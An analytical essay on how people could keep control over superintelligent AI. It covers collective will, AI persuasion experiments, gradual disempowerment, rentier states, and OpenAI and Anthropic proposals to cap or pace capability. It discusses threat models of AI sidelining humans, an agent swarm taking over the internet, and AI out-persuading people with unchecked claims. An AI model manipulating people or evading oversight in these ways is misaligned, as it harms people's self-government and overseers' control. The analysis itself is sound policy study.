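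The power to dismiss an expert is perhaps the most important protection, because people can use it without understanding the expert's reasoning. Voters who know nothing about economics can still remove a government after a recession. People can dismiss AI systems the same way, as long as they can see the results and have an alternative. If the human staff have left and all the alternatives come from a few companies, people can only choose between those suppliers.

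So the objection succeeds against anyone who wants people to understand everything AI systems do on their behalf, but it is a weaker defence of delegating as much as superintelligence would make possible. Today a minister who can't check a doctor's or an economist's advice still decides how much weight to give each. The train and retrial examples show how much can depend on that decision. If AI systems also choose the questions and combine the answers, people depend on them for much more than expertise.

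### What a collective will could be

Altman's hope of harnessing a "collective will" suggests that the public has one, ready for use. Suppose that three equal groups of voters rank three policies on powerful AI:

| | Favourite | Middle | Last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | Ban it | License it | Leave it free |
| Group 2 | License it | Leave it free | Ban it |
| Group 3 | Leave it free | Ban it | License it |

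Two of the three groups prefer a ban to licences, two prefer licences to freedom, and two prefer freedom to a ban. Whichever policy the government chooses, two-thirds of voters would prefer another. If they vote on two policies at a time, the winner depends on the order of the votes.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is not just a fault of majority voting. When there are at least three options, we might want a method for combining people's rankings that satisfies four modest demands:

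1. It gives a consistent group ranking, whatever the individual rankings are.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
3. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
4. No single person's ranking always decides.

Arrow showed that no method can satisfy all four. List notes that similar results hold when a group combines its members' beliefs, and the train example is one of the simplest cases.

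Greater intelligence would not remove the problem, because the problem is one of logic. A superintelligence ordered to carry out humanity's will would have to give up one of the four demands, and whoever chose which one would sometimes also be choosing the policy. But a collective will does sometimes exist. Sometimes nearly everyone agrees. Sometimes people's views line up along a single scale, say from strict to permissive, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Majority voting then gives a consistent answer. The third group in the example doesn't fit this pattern, because it wants freedom most but prefers a ban to the compromise.

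Discussion may help. In 2013 List and three colleagues compared people's rankings before and after deliberative polls, events at which a random sample of citizens hear from experts and argue with each other. Afterwards the rankings were closer to fitting a single scale. Participants were more likely to share a view of what was in dispute, even if they had not come to agree on the answer. But as Pettit points out in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, the deliberative ideal leaves open whether people should vote on the reasons they have debated or on the conclusion.

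AI systems may be able to reduce the time and effort that deliberation takes. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published an experiment with the Habermas Machine, a system named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who tied legitimate decisions to free discussion among equals. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on divisive political questions. The system drafted several statements that the group might accept, predicted how each member would rank them and used a simulated election to pick one. The members then criticised the statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views became less divided.

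This result was promising but fairly modest. The participants could read the statements, object to them and see their objections make a difference, so the process did quite well on the first two tests. But the researchers had chosen the questions, and the participants' agreement did not bind anyone. The simulated election also broke one of Arrow's demands, as every voting method does. A government that used such a system for real decisions would have to let people see and change its voting rule, and someone would have to check that the drafts did not steer groups towards conclusions that suited the developer.

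### Whose will it is if AI shapes it

A mediator tries to find out what people think, but AI systems can also change people's opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A comparison group chatted about a non-political topic.

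The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of humans tested. Their advantage was 8.2 points over ordinary people, 5.6 over the winners of a persuasion tournament, 4.6 over elite debaters and 5.9 over professional canvassers. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and could win up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. The AI system raised donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

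The advantage seems to come mainly from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

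*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier research with similar findings. Two large studies from 2025, one covering voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, found that AI systems persuade mostly by presenting facts and evidence. Results are mixed on whether tailoring messages to the individual helps.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign could still time its conversations for the week of a vote, and someone who talks to the same assistant every day may never go months without it, so the effect may not fade. But the participants were paid for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would talk to a campaign for that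 long without being paid.

Persuasion does not by itself make a people less free. Everyone gets their opinions partly from parents, newspapers and friends, and someone who changes her mind because she has learned a relevant fact is governing herself better than before. But the difference test can give a false pass. Suppose AI systems faithfully carry out whatever the public wants, but also supply most of the arguments people use to decide what they want. Outcomes would still change if people judged differently, but people would judge differently mainly when the systems, or the companies behind them, argued differently. The will that Altman hopes to harness would then belong largely to those companies.

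So the test has to be whether people could have reached another view. That requires arguments that don't all come from the same suppliers, and a way to find out which claims are false. Wide access to AI, which Altman's plan relies on, would help somewhat. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with rich ones, and that a large supply of facts could leave citizens better informed if the facts are true. But they also note that equal access would not remove the power of the companies that build the systems, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. In a referendum on how strictly to regulate AI companies, both campaigns might be relying on models made by those companies.

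## Whether institutions go on serving people they no longer need

Even if people keep a will of their own, institutions need a reason to act on it. So far they have usually had practical reasons, because governments and companies needed people to work, pay taxes, fight wars and buy things. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove these reasons. Gradual disempowerment is people's loss of influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover. The paper argues that this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

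### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues call an institution aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. People keep institutions aligned partly on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and partly without trying. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and she can pay for it because her own work is useful to somebody. Nobody in this chain has to care about her. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended mechanism matters more than the deliberate one, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

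Their argument comes down to five premises:

| Premise | Kind of claim |
| --- | --- |
| Institutions have served people partly because they needed them | Empirical, about the past |
| AI will remove the need | Empirical, a forecast |
| Competition penalises those who keep humans involved | Empirical, and partly observable now |
| Losses in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another | Empirical, but hard to test in advance |
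| The result may be irreversible | Partly empirical, partly a matter of what counts as irreversible |

To support the first premise, they point out that pay for human work has made up around 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. (Some official measures show labour's share falling since about 2000, but it is still large.) States need people too, since even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. In culture, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them.

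The second premise depends on how far AI progresses. Kulveit and colleagues include a chart, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last ones. So a few years of rising wages would not show that the premise is false.

Competition is the proposed reason people would let this happen. A company that makes its AI wait for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, and so may an army. Workers also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so eventually too few people can do those jobs and employers have to use AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an intermediate stage, in which people compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams outperform unaided people but produce work that reflects human values less well, important work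 can drift away from those values even while a person is involved in all of it.

Kulveit and colleagues' most interesting example of reinforcement is a remedy that backfires by moving the problem from the economy to politics. If workers lose their wages, the state can tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but people then depend on a state that no longer needs them for revenue. Their historical example is the tobacco industry, which used its profits to influence governments and public attitudes for decades. Yet many governments did eventually tax and restrict tobacco, which shows that reinforcement has limits. They also say that the links between institutions are neutral with respect to human values. If so, influence regained in one institution could spread to others too.

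They distinguish a relative loss of influence from an absolute one. In a relative loss, people may be richer than ever while AI systems direct most of the economy. In an absolute loss, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. Sienicki and Sienicki consider the danger existential when people permanently lose the means to revise the arrangement, so even a relative loss could qualify.

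*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress, and calls their forecasts "rather unlikely". It is reasonable to question that assumption, but the argument can survive pauses in progress. It fails only if AI never replaces people in the roles that give them influence.

### Dean Ball and the "silent consensus"

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who heads OpenAI's strategic futures team, gave a similar account in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026. The published version, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, says it reflects his own views. It describes a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and make products. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering. If the same happens throughout the world economy,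 markets may come to serve what machines demand at least as much as what people want.

Ball's "silent consensus" is the belief within the AI industry that something like this will happen. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people hold this belief because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they like the outcome. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, offers some anecdotal support. Someone who builds AI at a large company told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence exists. After three weeks in San Francisco, she had found that this view was not unusual. Nobody seems to have measured how common it is.

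In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) accepts most of Kulveit and colleagues' first premise. He writes that political power has always rested on soldiers, officials and taxpayers whose cooperation rulers needed, and he thinks people can be on their way to disempowerment while they still vote. But he rejects the idea that disempowerment is inevitable, and hopes people will use AI to extend their own abilities and become "a man expanded". He wants human institutions to keep the leading role in world affairs, even if they change a great deal, and power to be balanced so that no small group can dominate. He also wants a responsible human, or an organisation under human control, to be answerable for high-stakes actions by AI.

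The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile review of the lecture, describes a harsher programme. It says Ball wants developers to stop building the kinds of AI that could cause the most serious problems, and would use agreements and incentives because direct regulation might drive the work underground. It also says he would give up some liberal principles by restricting information about AI to a trusted few, and perhaps by nationalising the industry. The Harvard Crimson instead reports that Ball conceded many liberal principles might have to be abandoned if autonomous companies began to beat human competitors.

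The harsher measures may follow from Ball's own example. In the lecture, the company without human workers outperforms even rivals whose staff use AI, and the expanded man works for one of those losing rivals. Ball's hopeful alternative therefore works only if AI never becomes that good without people, or if something prevents such companies from winning.

Ball argues that the consensus is too pessimistic, since AI has displaced fewer people than pessimists would have predicted. He said that someone who had heard of today's systems five or ten years ago would probably have expected much higher unemployment. That is a good reason to distrust the pessimists' timing. But most employers still need people, so low unemployment is little evidence of how institutions will treat people they no longer need.

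### Need without power

The first premise needs correcting, because institutions do not always serve the people they need. Slaveholders in the American South depended on the work of enslaved people but did not serve their interests. After the Black Death made labour scarce in 14th-century Europe, peasants in much of the west won higher wages and more freedom, but lords in much of the east tied peasants more tightly to the land over the following centuries. The need for labour grew in both regions, but only some peasants could take advantage of it.

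Qatar provides more for its citizens than for the migrants its economy depends on. Only about one resident in ten is a citizen, and migrants do nearly all the work in the private sector. Citizens have free health care and schooling, and many have well-paid state jobs. Migrants have far fewer rights and risk deportation if they protest.

So being needed protects people mainly when they can refuse to cooperate. A state can also look after people it hardly needs as workers or taxpayers, which is a reason for optimism. Qatar does this, and it looks a lot like the society that lives on transfers. Its rulers have family ties to many citizens and good reason to keep them content. But those citizens do not choose their government. Qatar held one election for two-thirds of its advisory council, in 2021, and abolished such elections in 2024.

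### What oil revenue does to democracy

A rentier state is a country whose government gets most of its income from sources such as oil and little from taxing its citizens. It is the closest existing thing to a state that lives on AI profits, but the comparison can mislead. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on the use of AI, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens are mostly well provided for by world standards but lack the power to replace their rulers.

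The best-known statistical study is *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), in which Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, after he allowed for income, religion and other differences, and the pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross found some support for several explanations. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people have less reason to demand representation. They can also afford stronger security forces.

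But countries that depend on oil may have been less democratic to begin with. A weak state with few industries will look dependent on oil even if it has only a little. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries mainly with their own past, using data that for some countries go back to 1800. If oil harms democracy, a country should become less democratic as its reliance on oil grows, or at least be less democratic than it would otherwise have been. They found no such effect over the long run, and in some tests greater reliance on oil was associated with more democracy.

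Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that averages over such long periods hide a change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies owned much of the industry in poorer countries and kept a large share of the profits. Governments then took over many of the oil fields. When Andersen and Ross retested Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil began to hold back democracy around 1980. In 2011, Kevin Tsui had instead compared countries by when they discovered oil and how much they found. A country that found 100 billion barrels, about what Iraq had, was almost 20 percentage points below its expected level of democracy 30 years later.

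The evidence on the whole favours Ross, at least for recent decades, although the size of the effect is still in dispute. It suggests that the outcome depends on who collects the money and whether they need consent to collect it. But oil seems more likely to keep dictatorships in power than to destroy established democracies. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it still is.

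Norway's example is encouraging but inconclusive, because most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax despite the country's oil wealth. Qatar is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, but it was never a democracy. No firmly established democracy has yet stopped needing most of its people.

### Why elites shared the vote

If elites gave people the vote only because they feared or needed them, voters would have more reason to worry about AI. In 2000 Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson proposed that 19th-century elites in Europe extended the vote to avoid revolution. In a simplified version of their argument, a revolt succeeds with probability $p$ and would cost the elite $L$, while sharing the vote costs it $C$. The elite shares the vote if

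$$C < pL$$

Promising money would cost the elite less, but everyone knows it could break the promise once the crowds went home. The vote is harder to take back, so people accept it. If the elite would lose $L = 100$ in a successful revolt and $C = 20$ by giving way, it gives way whenever a revolt has more than a 20% chance of success. An AI system that predicted protests and ran police drones might reduce that chance to 5%, in which case the elite would refuse.

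There is good evidence for this in Britain. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck studied the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, in which farm workers broke threshing machines and burned hayricks. They found that constituencies near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The Reform Act followed a year later. Looking at extensions of the vote around the world, Adam Przeworski also found that poorer men mostly got the vote when there was a threat of unrest, but women mostly got it because parties hoped to win their votes.

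Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico suggested another peaceful route to a wider vote. Politicians can win over a small electorate by doing voters favours, but in a large one favours become too expensive, so politicians compete by offering things that help everyone, such as clean water. Part of the elite may therefore want a larger electorate even without the threat of revolt.

These studies support a weaker version of the first premise, that fear of ordinary people was a major cause of their gaining the vote but not the only one. The studies are better at explaining why people gained the vote than why they keep it. In an established democracy, a government that wants to abolish elections needs officials and soldiers to go along with it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could also do the work of these officials and soldiers.

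Needing people has not always made states treat them better, either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Agustina Paglayan's research on public schools as evidence that states invested in people they needed. But Paglayan found that governments often expanded primary schooling after violent internal conflict, to teach children obedience.

### A budget that depends less on wages

The US federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in fiscal year 2025, including about $1.75 trillion from payroll taxes and $2.66 trillion from individual income tax. If 70% of the income tax came from pay for work and the rest from investments and business income, taxes on labour provided about $3.6 trillion.

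Now suppose that AI takes over half of all paid work, measured by earnings, that taxes on labour fall in proportion, and that a tax on AI profits fills the gap:

| Source of revenue | Fiscal 2025 | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taxes on labour | $3.6 trillion (69%) | $1.8 trillion (35%) |
| New tax revenue from AI profits | – | $1.8 trillion (35%) |
| Everything else | $1.6 trillion (31%) | $1.6 trillion (31%) |
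| Total | $5.2 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

At the current corporate tax rate of 21%, the government would need about $8.6 trillion in taxable AI profits. American employers spend more than $15 trillion a year on pay and benefits. If half of that, a little under $8 trillion, became taxable profit, the government would fall only slightly short. But companies pay less than the full rate on many of their profits, and some would move profits abroad.

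But this replaces only the government's lost revenue, not the roughly $6 trillion in after-tax pay that workers have lost. Unless the economy grew, the government would have to take all of the profits to replace that pay too. If AI profits came to twice the lost pay, a 50% tax would cover both. That would require American output to grow by about a quarter, much less than Altman expects. A rich enough economy could afford to compensate everyone.

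Whether the government would do so depends partly on whom it needs to please. A policy that reduced Americans' earnings by 10% would cost the government about 7% of its revenue before the change and about 3.5% afterwards. The government would still have a financial reason to keep workers healthy and educated, but that reason would be half as strong. If AI took over nearly all work, it would almost disappear.

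Meanwhile, the government would have a new group to please. If five companies split the AI profits equally, each would provide about 7% of federal revenue. A company that threatened to leave would then have as much financial leverage as workers who earn a tenth of the country's pay have today, and five chief executives can agree on a demand more easily than 16 million workers can. The government could reply that the data centres are on its territory, but that would help only while they are hard to move.

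### Whether anything could replace need

The argument assumes that nothing else would protect people once institutions stopped needing them. Aligned AI is perhaps the most promising protection. An assistant that understood politics much better than its user could warn her that a dull bill would weaken her vote, and then argue against it on her behalf. Kulveit and colleagues propose such AI delegates, but they point out that every system can do what its own user wants while society as a whole drifts away from serving people. For example, a ministry's system could cut costs and a company's could raise profits while a citizen's system truthfully told her that she was losing influence.

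Superintelligent systems aligned with humanity as a whole would be a better answer, because they might refuse to help anyone sideline the public. But people would then keep their influence only because AI systems allowed them to, much like the people with a hidden overseer. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks most AI companies know that a plan to let AI take charge is deeply unwanted, but have no better one. He says every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

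Voters could also use their formal power to tax the owners of AI. Alaska shows that this can work up to a point. The state has no income tax, has long relied largely on oil revenue, and pays each resident a yearly dividend from an investment fund built from oil money. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by half, to about $1,000. Two years later Alaskans elected a candidate who had promised much larger payments, but the legislature did not approve the full amount. The voters had real influence without paying state income tax, although federal courts and federal law protect their right to vote.

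Taxing companies that operate worldwide is harder. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main rules. Those multinationals include most of the leading AI companies. Even if voters in a small country all agreed to tax AI profits, the country might have none that it could tax.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people could keep their voting rights while real power moves to automated processes. As human deliberation came to look inefficient, officials would delegate more to AI. People would then lose the skills they need to object, and eventually be unable to object at all. The last step seems the weakest, because the doctors in the colonoscopy study lost only part of their skill, and institutions can make people practise.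 The process is plausible if nobody intervenes, but people could intervene at several points.

Rights can also outlast the need that produced them. Americans lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, largely because it seemed unfair to draft people who could not vote. The draft ended two years later, and 18-year-olds kept the vote. But they also worked and paid taxes, so the country still needed them.

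Formal rights have also failed people whose work was still in demand. Black men in the United States gained a constitutional right to vote in 1870. Southern states later took it away in practice through poll taxes, literacy tests and other means. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. The right stayed in the Constitution, but for decades the federal government did little to enforce it. Norms probably delay such losses, but somebody with power has to keep defending those norms.

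The last possibility is that people would notice the danger and agree to stop it. They have begun to notice, since OpenAI itself now publishes warnings that people could lose control. Acting together is harder. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if some countries keep humans involved even though it costs more, the most powerful economies will be those whose people have the least influence. Countries have solved problems like this before, as when they agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It helped that a few companies made most of those chemicals and that substitutes were becoming available. Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems now, which should make an agreement easier. But there is no cheap substitute for a technology that could do nearly all work, and these companies may gain more influence over governments later.

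### Ownership of AI as a source of influence

People who don't work can still have influence through what they own, as retired people and rich heirs do. If AI systems did all the work and everyone owned a share of them, people could spend, invest and donate as they liked, and companies would still compete to sell them things.

The outcome depends heavily on who owns what at the start. In the United States, the richest tenth of households hold almost nine-tenths of all shares, and the poorer half hold about 1%. Suppose the AI companies in the budget example paid all their after-tax profits, about $6.8 trillion a year, to American households. If households owned these companies in the same proportions as they own shares now, those in the poorer half would get about $1,000 a year on average. If all households owned equal parts, each would get about $51,000.

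Equal ownership might not last. In the early 1990s Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people who needed money sold theirs cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry. People who keep their shares may also lose influence if other fortunes grow faster. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of English landowners, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

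Under Altman's plan, superintelligence would be cheap and widely available, but people could have access to it without owning any of it. A subscriber may get none of the profits and have no say in what the system does, and the company can raise the price or cancel the subscription. Someone who runs a model on her own computer is more independent, though she can't match a company with a million times as much computing power. A shareholder gets income, but she may never use the system, and a small shareholder has almost no say in how it works.

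These differences affect how well the other protections would work. Personal AI delegates need wide access to models and computing nearly as good as those their opponents use. Coordination is easier when only a few companies must agree, but concentrated ownership gives those companies more power to resist. It also makes it easier for a government to find the companies it needs to tax, and for those companies to lobby the government. Norms and rights depend least on ownership, since people can respect the rights of someone who owns nothing, but owners who control the police, the media and most of the tax revenue are better placed to ignore both.

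## Proposals for keeping people in control

In November 2026, several people leading efforts to build superintelligence said publicly that humans must stay in charge of it. Common Dreams reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." He wanted the industry to leave its "default path" and give all humans more agency. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, replied that Wang had offered no alternative and had not said that Meta would slow down. Other, more specific proposals would limit how capable AI becomes, slow its development, reserve certain jobs for humans, or give each person an AI representative.

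### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the AI is doing.

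The essay's most surprising claim is that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control. Such a system would presumably stop when people told it to, but they might not know when they should. If it proposed to rebuild a country's power grid in a way that no engineer could follow, the minister could say no but would have no basis for deciding whether to. She would also have to take the system's alignment on trust, because it is hard to confirm the aims of something whose reasoning nobody understands. A critic can answer that if people want to keep control, a perfectly aligned system would explain itself and leave them real choices. That is true, but people would then have control only because the system left it to them.

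The proposal mainly protects society as a people that governs itself, since a perfectly aligned system would presumably keep the population safe anyway. It assumes that developers can measure how far AI is ahead of people and that all of them will respect the same limit. It is also unclear whether "relative to people" includes what people can do with AI tools. If it does, every better AI system raises its own limit. If it doesn't, the limit may hardly move for decades.

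In 2023 OpenAI suggested a cap on how much AI capability could grow each year, and an international authority to inspect developers, modelled on the one for nuclear energy. A yearly cap would only slow the growth of AI's lead over people. The 2026 proposal is stricter because it would limit the lead itself, which could stop that growth, but it doesn't specify the size of the limit, an inspector or a penalty.

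### Whether perplexity measures what matters

OpenAI's preferred yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Let $p_i$ be the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Over $N$ tokens,

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

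Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the log-perplexity. If a passage has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the log-perplexity is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a model that was always certain and right would have a perplexity of 1.

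OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives these log-perplexities. The perplexities assume natural logarithms:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | New ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
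| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that new abilities keep appearing as the score improves, though nobody could have predicted which would appear at which score. Tests of particular skills, by contrast, soon become too easy to be informative. He wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will go beyond until they have better ways to monitor AI.

The measure has several weaknesses, most of which Pachocki acknowledges. It covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Later training can greatly increase a model's ability without improving its score. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. A limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all the progress between them.

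Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. OpenAI reported how well its models predict the company's internal code. Microsoft had access to the same test data and its model divides text into tokens in the same way, so it could report a comparable score, 0.819, but few other companies could.

Equal improvements in the score may also differ in importance, because some of any text is unpredictable and nobody knows how much. If the best possible log-perplexity is 0.60, the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equally large improvement from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error remaining at that point. Limits set at equal intervals in the score would therefore allow larger and larger leaps.

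For OpenAI's purpose, the worst problem with the scale may be that it doesn't usefully compare AI systems with people. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that humans were worse at predicting the next token than even quite small language models. By this measure, AI overtook people years ago, when it still could not do most of their work. Perplexity can help rank AI systems, but it does not show how far ahead of people they are in the ways that matter for control.

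OpenAI can reasonably reply that it wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and that an imperfect shared measure is better than none. A sudden improvement in perplexity could at least prompt developers to stop and test a model before they use it. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date.

### Slower development

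Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, mainly wants to control the pace of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because studying the models of 2023 to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models capable enough to learn from, and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

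AI's growing role in its own development and the attack on Hugging Face changed his mind about speed. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, and that democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of AI and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

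Amodei's essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies. Employees have some leverage because the companies compete to hire them, and Amodei uses this competition to spread good safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. But as AI takes over more of the research, companies will need fewer recruits, so employees may lose influence as the danger they warn about grows.

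In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on the same day as OpenAI's essay, Amodei proposed five elements for a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

1. Developers assess risks before they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test and audit models, and the authorities can block dangerous ones.
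3. Independent evaluators get nearly the same access as employees.
4. Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Models must meet safety standards that rise with their capability.

Anthropic is trying a shorter, 14-day wait that does not apply to safety and security research. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, the company says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

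How much such waits would slow AI depends on how long the rest of the work takes. Suppose a developer needs four months for each new generation of AI and the wait adds to that. A 14-day wait would reduce the pace by about 10%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce it by a third or more. If AI later shortened the other work to a week, even the 14-day wait would cut the pace by two-thirds. With a 90-day wait, a developer could complete at most four generations a year, however fast its AI systems worked. This is why Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. But a developer could keep using its older models during the wait, or make many improvements that are each too small to trigger it, so regulators would have to count such improvements together.

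Slower development helps protect the population from disasters and gives a self-governing people more time to decide what it wants. It does not determine where AI development leads, so a country that wastes the extra time may face the same problem a year or two later. The case for slowing down also rests on the assumption that developers can make AI safe if they are careful enough. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this with little argument.

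### Unenforceable, self-serving or too costly

Anthropic's voluntary limits are hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and that Anthropic decides when it is ready to begin and which research counts as safety work. Evaluators inside the company could help, but Mowshowitz says AI companies have not yet given them the promised full access.

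Companies can also change their promises. In 2023 Anthropic said that it would define the safety requirements for one risk level before its models reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found in 2025 that the company had released a model at the lower level without fully defining the requirements for the higher one. Anthropic replied that a later version of its policy had replaced the original promise. Even so, the change shows why a voluntary limit may not hold when it becomes expensive.

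Laws would be harder to abandon, but governments would have to be willing to pass them. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei's September essay, President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and a Chinese state newspaper called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead if Chinese developers carried on as before.

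Other critics distrust the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, thinks that large companies would write rules that only they can afford to follow, and that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulators themselves in check (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026).

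These are good reasons to keep the companies from writing the rules, but a self-interested company can still propose a useful rule. Parts of Amodei's plan would also burden Anthropic. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed every regulation. His rules would cover only developers at or near the frontier, which would exempt most small companies but not one that was about to catch up.

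The strongest argument against delay comes from Amodei's own life. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 10 million people die of cancer each year, so if AI were going to end those deaths, delaying it by six weeks would lead to more than a million deaths. The real number is probably much smaller, because new treatments also need laboratory work and clinical trials, which may continue during the delay. A delay that reduced the chance of human extinction by one in 5,000 would save more lives on average than it lost. But nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will count only the deaths from delay.

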